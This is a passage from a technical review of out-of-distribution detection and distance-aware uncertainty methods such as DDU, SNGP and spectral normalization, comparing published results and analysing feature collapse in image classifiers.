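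Standard test sets such as MNIST contain few ambiguous images, so this problem rarely shows up on them. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built *Dirty-MNIST*, which mixes 60,000 ordinary training digits with 60,000 ambiguous ones. To make the ambiguous digits, they used a generative network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. They blended the codes of two digits, turned the result into an image, and drew its labels from the probabilities that an ensemble of digit classifiers assigned to it. They discarded images when the ensemble's disagreement suggested they were junk.

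Three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST then had to separate its test digits from FashionMNIST clothing, with these AUROCs:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, from the 1990s) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 (deeper, no residual blocks) | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy was mediocre at separating clothing from digits for all three networks because it was also high for many ambiguous digits. The density worked almost perfectly, but only with the constrained network. Because identical features must have identical densities, the near-total separation in the last row means that almost no clothing picture received the features of a digit. The other two rows are weaker evidence of feature collapse, since two inputs can have equal densities but very different features. The networks also differ in more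 than their constraints, so the table does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

### Results on photographs

For the tests on photographs, Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC for three sets of unfamiliar images. One of them, Tiny-ImageNet, contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
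|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Feature density, no spectral normalization | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the five-network ensemble with a single network, and its 96.0% classification accuracy equaled that of the plain softmax network. Its lead over SNGP is less certain, because SNGP scored slightly higher than DDU on SVHN when Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score.

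Fitting Gaussians to the features of an unconstrained network already accounts for about half of DDU's improvement over softmax entropy on SVHN and for most of it on the other two sets. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization. Their results with CIFAR-100 as the training set are more favorable to normalization. It raised the density's AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831, moving it from below to above softmax entropy's 0.815. On SVHN, the density's AUROC was 0.875 with or without normalization.

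ImageNet was much harder. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because ordinary classifiers are confidently wrong about them. Unsurprisingly, given that selection, softmax entropy was at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51. DDU reached 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one, compared with 0.555 and 0.580 for the disagreement within an ensemble of three. DDU was the best of the methods, but even at 0.632 it ranks an unfamiliar image as less uncertain than a familiar one more than a third of the time.

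### A classifier that has seen the answers

A poor AUROC can mean that the features lack the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar input, or that they contain it but the score doesn't capture it. Li and colleagues, who published a shorter version of their paper at ICML 2025, designed an experiment to distinguish these two causes. Using features from four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from OOD images and tested it on held-out images. They called this classifier an *oracle* because it learns from examples of the OOD data, which a detector in use would not have.

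Li and colleagues attribute the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 to *indistinguishable features*. To measure the effect of *irrelevant features*, they reduced the feature vectors to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions along which the familiar and OOD features together varied most, and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This choice also requires OOD data. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.75 with all directions and 0.86 with the selected ones, while the oracle has 0.90. Of the score's total shortfall of 0.25, indistinguishable features then account for 0.10, irrelevant features for 0.11 and other causes for 0.04.

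Li and colleagues describe the first part as irreducible for any score computed from the features. A linear classifier cannot establish this, because it can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose there is one feature, with familiar inputs near 0, half of the OOD inputs near 5 and the other half near −5. A linear score ranks half of the OOD inputs above the familiar ones and half below, so its AUROC is 0.5, but distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. The oracle's shortfall is therefore an estimate of what the features lack, and a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

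The clearest case of indistinguishable features is a ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which classified 95% of test images correctly. The features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537. A network can distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks by fur, legs or eyes, which dogs also have. If dogs had been a fourth class, training would have rewarded features that separate them from cats.

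This example is feature collapse with real photographs. Preserving pixel distances might not prevent it, since a dog can be as close to a cat in pixel space as another cat is. Li and colleagues tested ordinary networks without the constraints that DDU uses, so their split does not show how much of the shortfall those constraints would remove.

### Too many directions

Choosing the relevant directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained much of the information, but the score did not use it well.

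Random variation in many directions can hide a large difference in one. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar inputs, and OOD inputs differ only by being 4 units higher on average in the first feature. The squared distance from the familiar average is about 100 for a familiar input, with a standard deviation of about 14, and about 116 for an OOD input. Using this distance to detect OOD inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.77. Using the squared distance in the first feature alone would give 0.995.

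Different kinds of unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in different directions. For the smaller transformer, Li and colleagues selected the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Using these directions improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but worsened detection of textures and of photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive cannot tell which directions to keep.

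Some detectors are meant to infer the relevant directions from the training data alone. *Relative Mahalanobis*, for example, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, to cancel variation unrelated to class. Li and colleagues found that it helped on ResNets but had negligible or negative effects on transformers. ViM, which combines features with logits, gave similar results.

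### A better density, a worse detector

Weighting directions unequally also causes problems in the density model itself. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to a ResNet-50's features, with a shared covariance matrix. They then moved that matrix step by step toward the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Each step made the model fit familiar features less well but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

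One explanation is that dividing by the variance discounts the directions in which familiar inputs vary most. In the two-feature example, a shift of 6 units in the first feature adds 4 to the squared distance, no more than a shift of 1 unit in the second. If unfamiliar objects differ from familiar ones mainly in the features that vary a lot, the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to most of the difference.

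There is a more basic reason why an accurate density need not make a good detector. Given an input's features $h$, the odds that it is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid h)}{p(\text{familiar}\mid h)}=\frac{p(h\mid\text{OOD})}{p(h\mid\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{familiar})}.$$

The last fraction is the same for all inputs, so the best ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities. DDU estimates only the denominator, the density of familiar inputs. Ranking by low density is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over feature space, because the numerator is then constant. Under feature collapse, OOD inputs instead concentrate where familiar inputs are common.

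Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$ that has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The correct density of familiar inputs is highest at 0, so a detector based on it flags very negative numbers as well as large positive ones, and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar inputs far to the left assigns lower density to larger numbers across the range of the data, and has an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible. But choosing this model requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs lie.

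Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already defended the ratio of densities as a principled method, not merely a fix for failing detectors. But computing the ratio requires the density of OOD inputs, and in most applications the developer does not know what those inputs will be.

### Ensembles, outliers and larger networks

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies, including epistemic uncertainty. They took features from a trained ResNet-18 and fitted a new output layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, using the Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about the layer's weights. As they added training data, that uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a layer with fixed weights. They make the same objection to deep ensembles, which they regard as another way to represent uncertainty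 about the weights.

The objection does not apply to DDU in the same way. Mukhoti and colleagues justify the density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because it rises at an input once that input joins the training set. Adding more cats and dogs to the training set does not raise the density at an airplane if the airplane's features lie away from theirs. Only under that condition can DDU still mark the airplane as uncertain after training on unlimited cats and dogs.

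*Outlier exposure* trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of unfamiliar images. Confidence enhancing data augmentation, described earlier, does much the same with noise. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way with one that was also trained on photographs from Tiny-ImageNet classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar objects but not on MNIST digits, which look little like the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and reduced it by more than 10% on familiar objects that came from other sources or had added blur, noise or similar corruptions.

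Adding an "other" class for unfamiliar inputs had a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Larger networks and more varied training data help. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of unfamiliar images that softmax confidence accepted at the 95% threshold fell from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. But the linear oracle still had a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points with the transformer's features, and the best practical detector remained well below the oracle. Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection improved sharply because ImageNet-OOD is drawn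 from that collection, so its images were no longer unfamiliar to them.

### Contaminated tests

A low AUROC can also come from a mistake in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher, reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that had to recognize office memos as unfamiliar. The network had been trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them, so the detector was scored as failing when it correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

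Balachandran proposes a warning sign for such leaks: a linear oracle has an AUROC near 1 while every ordinary detector stays below 0.65. In a controlled trial, this check identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised a false alarm on one of 32 clean tests, although these tests shared networks and datasets and so were not independent. Among 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair and not to a leak. Such leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the results of Li and colleagues.

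The cleaned-up tests also support the distinction between missing and unused information. Across 19 of them, covering seven datasets, the oracle's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The oracle here used the changes in a network's features when Balachandran switched off some of its attention heads (components of a transformer), not the features themselves. The same gap between the oracle and the other detectors appeared with this different signal, which suggests that it is not specific to the Mahalanobis score.

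A different form of contamination affects the OOD images themselves. Balachandran cites work by Bitterwolf and others, who found that in some widely used OOD sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images show objects from ImageNet's own classes. A detector of unfamiliar objects should not flag those images, so some of the apparent overlap between OOD and ImageNet features may come from images wrongly labeled as OOD.

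### The case for one forward pass

Li and colleagues call the use of ordinary classifiers for OOD detection fundamentally misspecified. But a score that measures something slightly different from whether an input is OOD can still be useful if the two usually agree. They agree well when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives house numbers, where DDU reaches 0.979, but badly when a classifier trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks receives dogs. The agreement depends on how varied the training classes are and how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble them.

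DDU also needs little computation. It uses one network, one extra pass through the training data and, for each new input, one forward pass and a comparison with the class Gaussians. In the CVPR version, Mukhoti and colleagues also applied it to *semantic segmentation*, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They report better uncertainty estimates than a deep ensemble with much less computation. Running an ensemble of five networks may be too slow for a system that must process many camera frames a second.

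*Active learning* offers a test that does not depend on a choice of OOD set. A program starts with a few labeled examples and repeatedly picks which unlabeled ones a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues began with 20 labeled MNIST digits and added 5 at a time. DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, compared with 245 for softmax entropy. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when it chose by disagreement among the networks and 185 when it chose by total uncertainty.

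The gap widened when the pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got past about 50% because it kept selecting digits that nobody can read reliably. DDU also did much better than SNGP, DUQ and the density of an unconstrained VGG-16. This is strong evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful in practice, at least for small images.

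DDU does not necessarily measure epistemic uncertainty in every sense of the term. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods, including DDU, SNGP and deep ensembles. One of their tests measured how well each method identifies *regret*, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect model would avoid. If people looking at a blurry photograph are split 70/30 between cat and dog, a model that also predicts 70/30 has no regret, while one that predicts 99/1 has a lot. They estimated the true split from about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

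The methods' ranking by regret was almost unrelated to their ranking by OOD detection. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and 0.04 for more distant sets. This is partly expected, because regret here concerns familiar images and OOD detection concerns unfamiliar ones. The correlation between OOD detection and active learning was also only about 0.35. On a face-age dataset, the rankings by regret and OOD detection agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47, so the disagreement varies with the data. A developer who needs a method to detect when a classifier's answer is wrong by more than it has to be should test that ability directly, because a high AUROC against house numbers is weak evidence of it.

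## Do these networks really preserve distance?

SNGP, DUE and DDU all use spectral normalization on the argument that if the correction in every residual block is small enough, the network cannot shrink any distance by more than a fixed factor. The argument only works if each block returns as many numbers as it receives. Image classifiers don't meet this condition, because they reduce thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the guarantee then no longer holds. Several of them had worked on DUQ and DUE.

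### Fewer features than pixels

Their first theorem is that a function from $n$ numbers to fewer than $n$ numbers is never bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound would give any two different inputs different features, and the upper bound would make the features change continuously with the input. A theorem L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911 rules out this combination when the output has fewer dimensions than the input.

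If a network maps two input numbers continuously to one feature, every circle in the input plane has two opposite points with the same feature. If the first of two opposite points has the larger feature, moving both half a turn around the circle swaps them, so the second then has the larger feature. Because the feature changes continuously, the two values are equal at some angle in between. Those two inputs are a full diameter apart, and the circle can be any size. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to spheres in any number of dimensions, so every ReLU classifier with fewer features than pixel values also gives the same features to some pair of inputs a full diameter apart.

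Small steps also make it easy to get close to such a pair. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values and a Wide ResNet typically has 640 features, so at any photograph there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Suppose a step in such a direction changes the features by the square of its length. Then 1,000 steps of 0.01, all in roughly the same direction, cover a distance of 10 and change the features by at most 0.1. With 10,000 steps of 0.001, the distance is the same and the features change by at most 0.01.

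The theorem covers all possible arrays of pixel values, nearly all of which look like noise. It leaves open whether a network preserves distances among photographs, which may occupy a small part of that space. For example, a function that keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$ collapses the plane, but it preserves every distance between points with $x_2=0$.

The other gap is the loose limit on the weights, which is not unique to SNGP. Papers on these methods typically set the limit between 3 and 6, so the guarantee would not hold even if the networks did not reduce dimension.

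### What survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues proposed that the networks preserve coarse differences between images, a weaker property that could explain why the methods still work. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Patterns with low *spatial frequency* change slowly across the image, such as the shading of a sky, and those with high spatial frequency change quickly, such as fine stripes.

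Networks shrink an image by applying a filter and then keeping, for example, every second value. If the values in a row are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second one gives 1, 1, 1, 1, the same result as a solid white row. The slower pattern 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and remains recognizable. In general, keeping every $D$th value preserves patterns up to $1/D$ of the highest frequency that the original grid could represent. Averaging neighboring values first turns the fast stripes into uniform gray, which avoids confusing them with white but still loses the stripes.

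The question is then whether residual blocks keep the low frequencies apart until the image shrinks. Within a block, a convolution rescales each frequency separately, and batch normalization rescales a whole channel. ReLU is harder to analyze because it sets some pixels to zero and leaves others alone, which mixes the frequencies. Let $H$ be a filter that removes all frequencies above a cutoff, and let the block compute $f(x)=x+g(x)$, where $g$ is α-Lipschitz with $\alpha<1$. Theorem 2 of Smith and colleagues states that

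$$\lVert H(f(x))-H(f(y))\rVert\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\lVert H(x)-H(y)\rVert$$

if low frequencies dominate the difference $x-y$. By this they mean that the low-frequency band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width. To cover a whole network, the condition must also hold for the difference between the outputs of every block, which they could not prove.

The condition is too weak even for one block. Suppose one row has the values 3, 3, −2, 3 (values inside a network can be negative), another row is all zeros, and the filter $H$ keeps only the average. The difference between the rows has an average of 1.75, and each of its other three frequency components has a size of 1.25, so the low frequency dominates. ReLU changes the −2 to 0 and raises the average to 2.25. If the block then multiplies by −7/9, its correction has an average of −1.75. This exactly cancels the original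 average, so both rows have an average of 0 after the block, although the correction stretches no distance by more than 7/9. The proof fails in such cases because it treats the sizes of mixed frequencies as if they could only add up, but the frequencies can also cancel.

Under a stricter condition, some of the low-frequency distance does survive. It has to make up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole distance between $x$ and $y$, which means more than 90% when $\alpha=0.9$. This is enough because the correction can shrink the low-frequency distance by at most $\alpha\lVert x-y\rVert$.

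### Measurements on trained networks

The theorem could still describe what networks do, despite its flawed proof. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, modified to fit the analysis better, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They then checked whether each block's correction reduced the low-frequency distance between pairs of images, as the theorem requires.

On CIFAR-10, the network passed the check in every case and every block, whether the limit on the spectral norm was 0.9, looser (up to 9), or absent. The smaller networks trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST also passed every check with limits below 1. Without normalization, the share of cases that passed fell to 86% in one block for FashionMNIST and 60% in one block for MNIST. Networks with loose limits often failed the check early in training but mostly passed it by the end, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

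Their theorem's condition held much less often than its conclusion. Low frequencies dominated 66% of the CIFAR-10 inputs and between 17% and 95% of block outputs, depending on the block. The evidence that coarse distances survive therefore comes from the measurement, not the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 the measurement shows no role for spectral normalization.

The table shows the same networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their AUROC for detecting two sets of unfamiliar images, averaged over five training runs.

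| Limit on the spectral norm | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| none | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

The differences on SVHN are about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the limit of 0.9 is clearly worse than no limit, and it is the only limit in the table for which the theory makes a prediction.

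### Pairs of images with nearly the same features

Smith and colleagues also devised an algorithm that constructs examples of feature collapse. It starts from a photograph, adds a tiny random change, and then takes many random steps. Before each step, it computes the direction in pixel space that would move the features away from their original position fastest, and removes the part of the step that points that way. The image drifts away from the photograph while its features stay nearly where they were.

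On CIFAR-10 the algorithm moved images by a distance of 4.47, or about 0.08 per pixel value. The features moved by 0.67 in a network without spectral normalization, and by 0.62, 0.71 and 0.89 in networks with normalization limits of 9, 6 and 0.9. Normalization therefore made the network somewhat more sensitive at the two lower limits, but slightly less sensitive at 9. Part of the difference may come from scale, since differently trained networks can produce features of different overall size.

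Smith and colleagues found that coarse changes to an image moved the features less than fine-grained ones, the opposite of what the frequency account predicts. In the network with a limit of 0.9, the features moved by 0.63 when the steps were restricted to low frequencies, compared with 0.90 for high frequencies. They attribute this to violations of the dominance condition inside the network. When they inserted filters after every block to remove the high frequencies, the algorithm could no longer make coarse changes without moving the features. This agrees with the stricter condition above, because the filters leave little besides low frequencies in the differences. But the filters made the classifier much less accurate.

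The algorithm's success shows that, even with a limit on the weights, collapse can happen in directions where the theory was supposed to prevent it. Because the algorithm searches for collapse deliberately, we can't conclude from this that unfamiliar photographs collapse in practice.

### Regularizer or architecture

If the theory fails, the improvements reported for these methods still need an explanation. Spectral normalization might help for some other reason, or most of the benefit might come from residual connections, which every spectrally normalized network in these studies has and many of the weaker comparison networks lack.

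Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effects of residual connections and spectral normalization. They used DUE and NatPN, which estimates the density of the features with a more flexible model than DDU's Gaussians. They ran each method on a network without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalization. In a test with points in the plane, the two classes differed only in their horizontal position. The network without residual connections tended to lose the vertical position. Residual connections alone mostly prevented this, and adding spectral normalization with a loose limit changed the result little.

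On images, the additional constraint improved OOD detection for simple tasks such as MNIST, but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or for Camelyon, a collection of medical images. It also made classifiers less accurate on shifted versions of familiar images. For example, Charpentier and colleagues made coloured MNIST by removing one of the three colour channels from pictures of digits, and networks trained on plain MNIST recognized these digits less well with the constraint than without it.

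Charpentier and colleagues suggest that keeping properties unrelated to the task might introduce spurious correlations. They did not test this, and it does not fit this experiment well, because plain MNIST digits are gray and their color cannot correlate with the label. A simpler explanation is that a network that preserves color places a red digit away from the gray ones, where its output layer has had no training. Preserving color would then help to flag the red digit as unfamiliar but make it harder to classify.

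The paper's title also mentions a prior, the prediction a method falls back on when it has no relevant data. Charpentier and colleagues tested the prior separately, on CIFAR-100 and Camelyon rather than coloured digits, and found that the choice of prior hardly mattered. For DUE on CIFAR-100, five kernels gave accuracies between 71.7% and 71.9%.

Another remedy for feature collapse trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the features, so that the classifier keeps more information. With data in the plane, the features still collapsed to a single dimension. With CIFAR images, the reconstructions were blurry, which suggests that a network can achieve a fairly low reconstruction loss while discarding detail. The second network also took its input from before the final pooling step, so information it used could still be lost before reaching the features.

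More varied training data made a larger difference than any of these constraints. With a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DUE's average AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images was 0.80 without pretraining, 0.82 after pretraining on CIFAR-100, and 0.90 after pretraining on ImageNet.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (ICML 2022) tested the role of distance preservation by varying the strength of the constraint. If these methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularization should improve OOD detection, at least up to a point. In networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, OOD detection had little relation to the strength of DUQ's gradient penalty or of spectral normalization. It was related only to the strength of a reconstruction loss and of dropout. The paper's explanation is that pixel distance is a poor metric for images, so preserving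 it more strictly brings little benefit.

This test used a small fully connected network with three hidden layers, and the paper mentions no residual connections. Without them, limiting the weights through spectral normalization does not stop a network from shrinking distances. The result is therefore better evidence against the gradient penalty, which needs no particular architecture, than against spectral normalization.

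### Reading an earlier layer

Collapse may also matter less if the detector uses an earlier layer instead of the last one. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) attach a distance-aware output to an earlier layer without retraining the network, and call this a *probabilistic skip connection*.

Jimenez and Katzfuss choose the most accurate layer that has not collapsed. They judge collapse by their ratio of within-class to total variation, and accuracy by a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average at that layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, several layers met both requirements without spectral normalization. Adding normalization delayed the collapse until the last layer but lowered accuracy in nearly all the earlier layers.

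The outputs of an intermediate layer have many more dimensions than the final feature vector, so the method keeps only the directions in which they vary most. It then fits one Gaussian per class to detect unfamiliar inputs, as DDU does, and a linear classifier with uncertain weights to make predictions.

Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the Dirty-MNIST test, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, had an AUROC of 0.93 with features from its last layer and 1.00 with features from an earlier one. The network therefore still contained the features the detector needed, and neither residual connections nor a constraint was necessary to keep them.

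For a ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.99 with the earlier layer, with spectral normalization, and with neither. This test is too easy to show a benefit from either method, and the result supports the view that residual connections are mainly responsible for preserving distance. Spectral normalization also lowered the AUROC for telling ambiguous digits from clear ones by the entropy of the prediction, from 0.97 for the plain network to 0.84.

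The new method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images from 2.3 percentage points to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. But the main tests of unfamiliar inputs used only small pictures of digits and clothing. The choice of layer also depends entirely on familiar images. A layer can keep the variation among cats while already placing foxes among them, and the ratio would not detect this.

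Jimenez and Katzfuss describe the chosen layer as satisfying the bi-Lipschitz condition. This cannot hold for all pixel arrays, because the compressed features have fewer dimensions than the image. It can hold only for the distances they define, which are between realistic images that differ in meaning. Nobody can compute these distances directly, so the two numbers for each layer are used as substitutes.

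For photographs, the evidence favors architecture over regularization as the main reason networks avoid feature collapse. Smith and colleagues got the same or better results on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalization, and Charpentier and colleagues found that collapse returned when they removed residual connections. The evidence for normalization is strongest when the training set has many classes or the data are not photographs. It helped DDU detect Tiny-ImageNet photographs as out-of-distribution after training on CIFAR-100, and it helped SNGP slightly with DNA sequences. These gains are inconsistent, and no current theory predicts where they will appear.

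### Wrong answers in fog, rain and darkness

A detector that recognizes house numbers as unfamiliar may still not help identify a classifier's mistakes on familiar scenes in bad weather. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* also tested this. It trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on versions of the photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. It then measured how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. Here, an AUROC of 1 means that every wrong prediction is more uncertain than every right one.

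The same test on street scenes used semantic segmentation, with classes such as road, car and building. One dataset, Cityscapes-C, adds corruptions to real photographs. The other, CARLA-C, comes from a driving simulator in which the researchers lowered the sun from midday to below the horizon and increased the rain. The comparison included deep ensembles and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random units during prediction and averages several passes.

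| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

According to the paper, SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy. The paper's figures support this on three of the four datasets, but the two methods practically tied on CARLA-C. DUQ was slightly worse than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10, and its training failed on CIFAR-100 because the class centroids became unstable. DDU was the worst method on every dataset except Cityscapes-C, where a reconstruction-based density method did equally badly. On CARLA-C, DDU was worse than random guessing.

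DDU did poorly partly because the comparison used only its feature density and left out its softmax entropy. A car in light rain can have low feature density and so rank as more uncertain than the border between a car and the road on a clear day, even though the car is easier to label. Identifying wrong answers therefore requires the entropy as well. SNGP does better because its uncertainty comes from the predicted probabilities, which reflect both how unfamiliar an input is and how ambiguous its label is.

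Softmax entropy also has a serious failure that doesn't show up in the averages. When the sun was below the horizon, all the segmentation networks labeled large parts of the sky as building. The softmax network was confident about the mislabeled sky and uncertain mainly along the borders between objects. SNGP, Monte Carlo dropout and the reconstruction method assigned high uncertainty to more of the mislabeled sky pixels.

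### Unstable rankings

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* reports OOD results that differ sharply from those of the methods' developers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, it gives an AUROC of 0.663 for DDU, 0.925 for SNGP and 0.937 for an ensemble. In Mukhoti and colleagues' earlier tests, DDU reached 0.979 and matched the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, DDU scored 0.913 in the earlier tests and 0.638 in the later study. The later study's best results, 0.992 on SVHN and 0.921 on CIFAR-100, came from contrastive pretraining, in which a network first learns to match altered copies of the same image.

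Differences in training probably account for much of the gap. The later study's DDU network classified 88% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 96% for Mukhoti and colleagues' network. The later study also chose the strength of each method's regularization by its loss on familiar images, which does not measure how well the method detects unfamiliar ones. This procedure set DUQ's gradient penalty to zero, so the study's DUQ results are for a version without its protection against feature collapse.

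DDU can therefore match an ensemble on small photographs if the network is accurate and has the right architecture, but it can do much worse than an ordinary softmax classifier. SNGP's results vary less between studies and usually fall between those of softmax and an ensemble. Paplhám and colleagues found that rankings for different uses of uncertainty agree only weakly, so no single ranking would show which method is best overall.

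## A worked example in which shape and background disagree

A small calculation shows how a distance-aware classifier responds to the duck in the forest, which has the shape of a waterbird but a background typical of landbirds. The example is invented for illustration.

Two numbers describe each photograph. The first is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. In training, every waterbird is at (+1, +1) and every landbird is at (−1, −1). The duck in the forest is at (+1, −1).

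The output layer is a Gaussian process with the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, the same one that SNGP uses. To keep the arithmetic short, it has one noise-free training point per class, with the label +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Let $k_A$ be the kernel value between the new input and the waterbird point, $k_B$ the value between the new input and the landbird point, and $\rho$ the value between the two training points. The predicted mean and variance are then

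$$m=\frac{k_A-k_B}{1-\rho},\qquad v=1-\frac{k_A^2+k_B^2-2\rho\,k_Ak_B}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A mean near +1 indicates a waterbird and a mean near −1 a landbird. The variance is 0 at either training point and approaches 1 far from both.

### One duck, several sets of features

Suppose the network's features keep only the background. The duck's feature is then −1, the same as the landbird's, so the mean is −1 and the variance is 0. This is feature collapse again, and no other output layer could do better. Here the network drops a property that predicts the label perfectly, whereas in the earlier example it dropped a number unrelated to the label.

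Now suppose the features keep both shape and background, at equal scale. The duck is at a distance of 2 from both training points, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.96. The model is undecided, and its variance shows that it has little relevant data, which is the best result a distance-based method can give here. An ordinary linear layer with equal weights on the two features would also give 50%, because their contributions cancel.

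A network can also keep both features but at different scales. The table shows what happens as the network multiplies the shape by smaller factors while the background stays at ±1.

| Factor for the shape | Distance to the landbird | Distance to the waterbird | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.97 | 0.04 |
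| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

With a factor of 0.1, the features still contain all the information about the shape, and the mapping is bi-Lipschitz with a lower factor of 0.1. But the model classifies the duck as a landbird with almost no variance. If the features of ordinary landbirds differ from one another by 0.2 or more, no threshold can flag the duck without also flagging many ordinary landbirds.

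This can happen even with a tight limit on the weights. Suppose a network has ten residual blocks, and the correction in each stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.1, a much stricter limit than anyone uses in practice. Each block can still multiply the shape by 0.9 and the background by 1.1, so after ten blocks the shape has shrunk more than sevenfold relative to the background.

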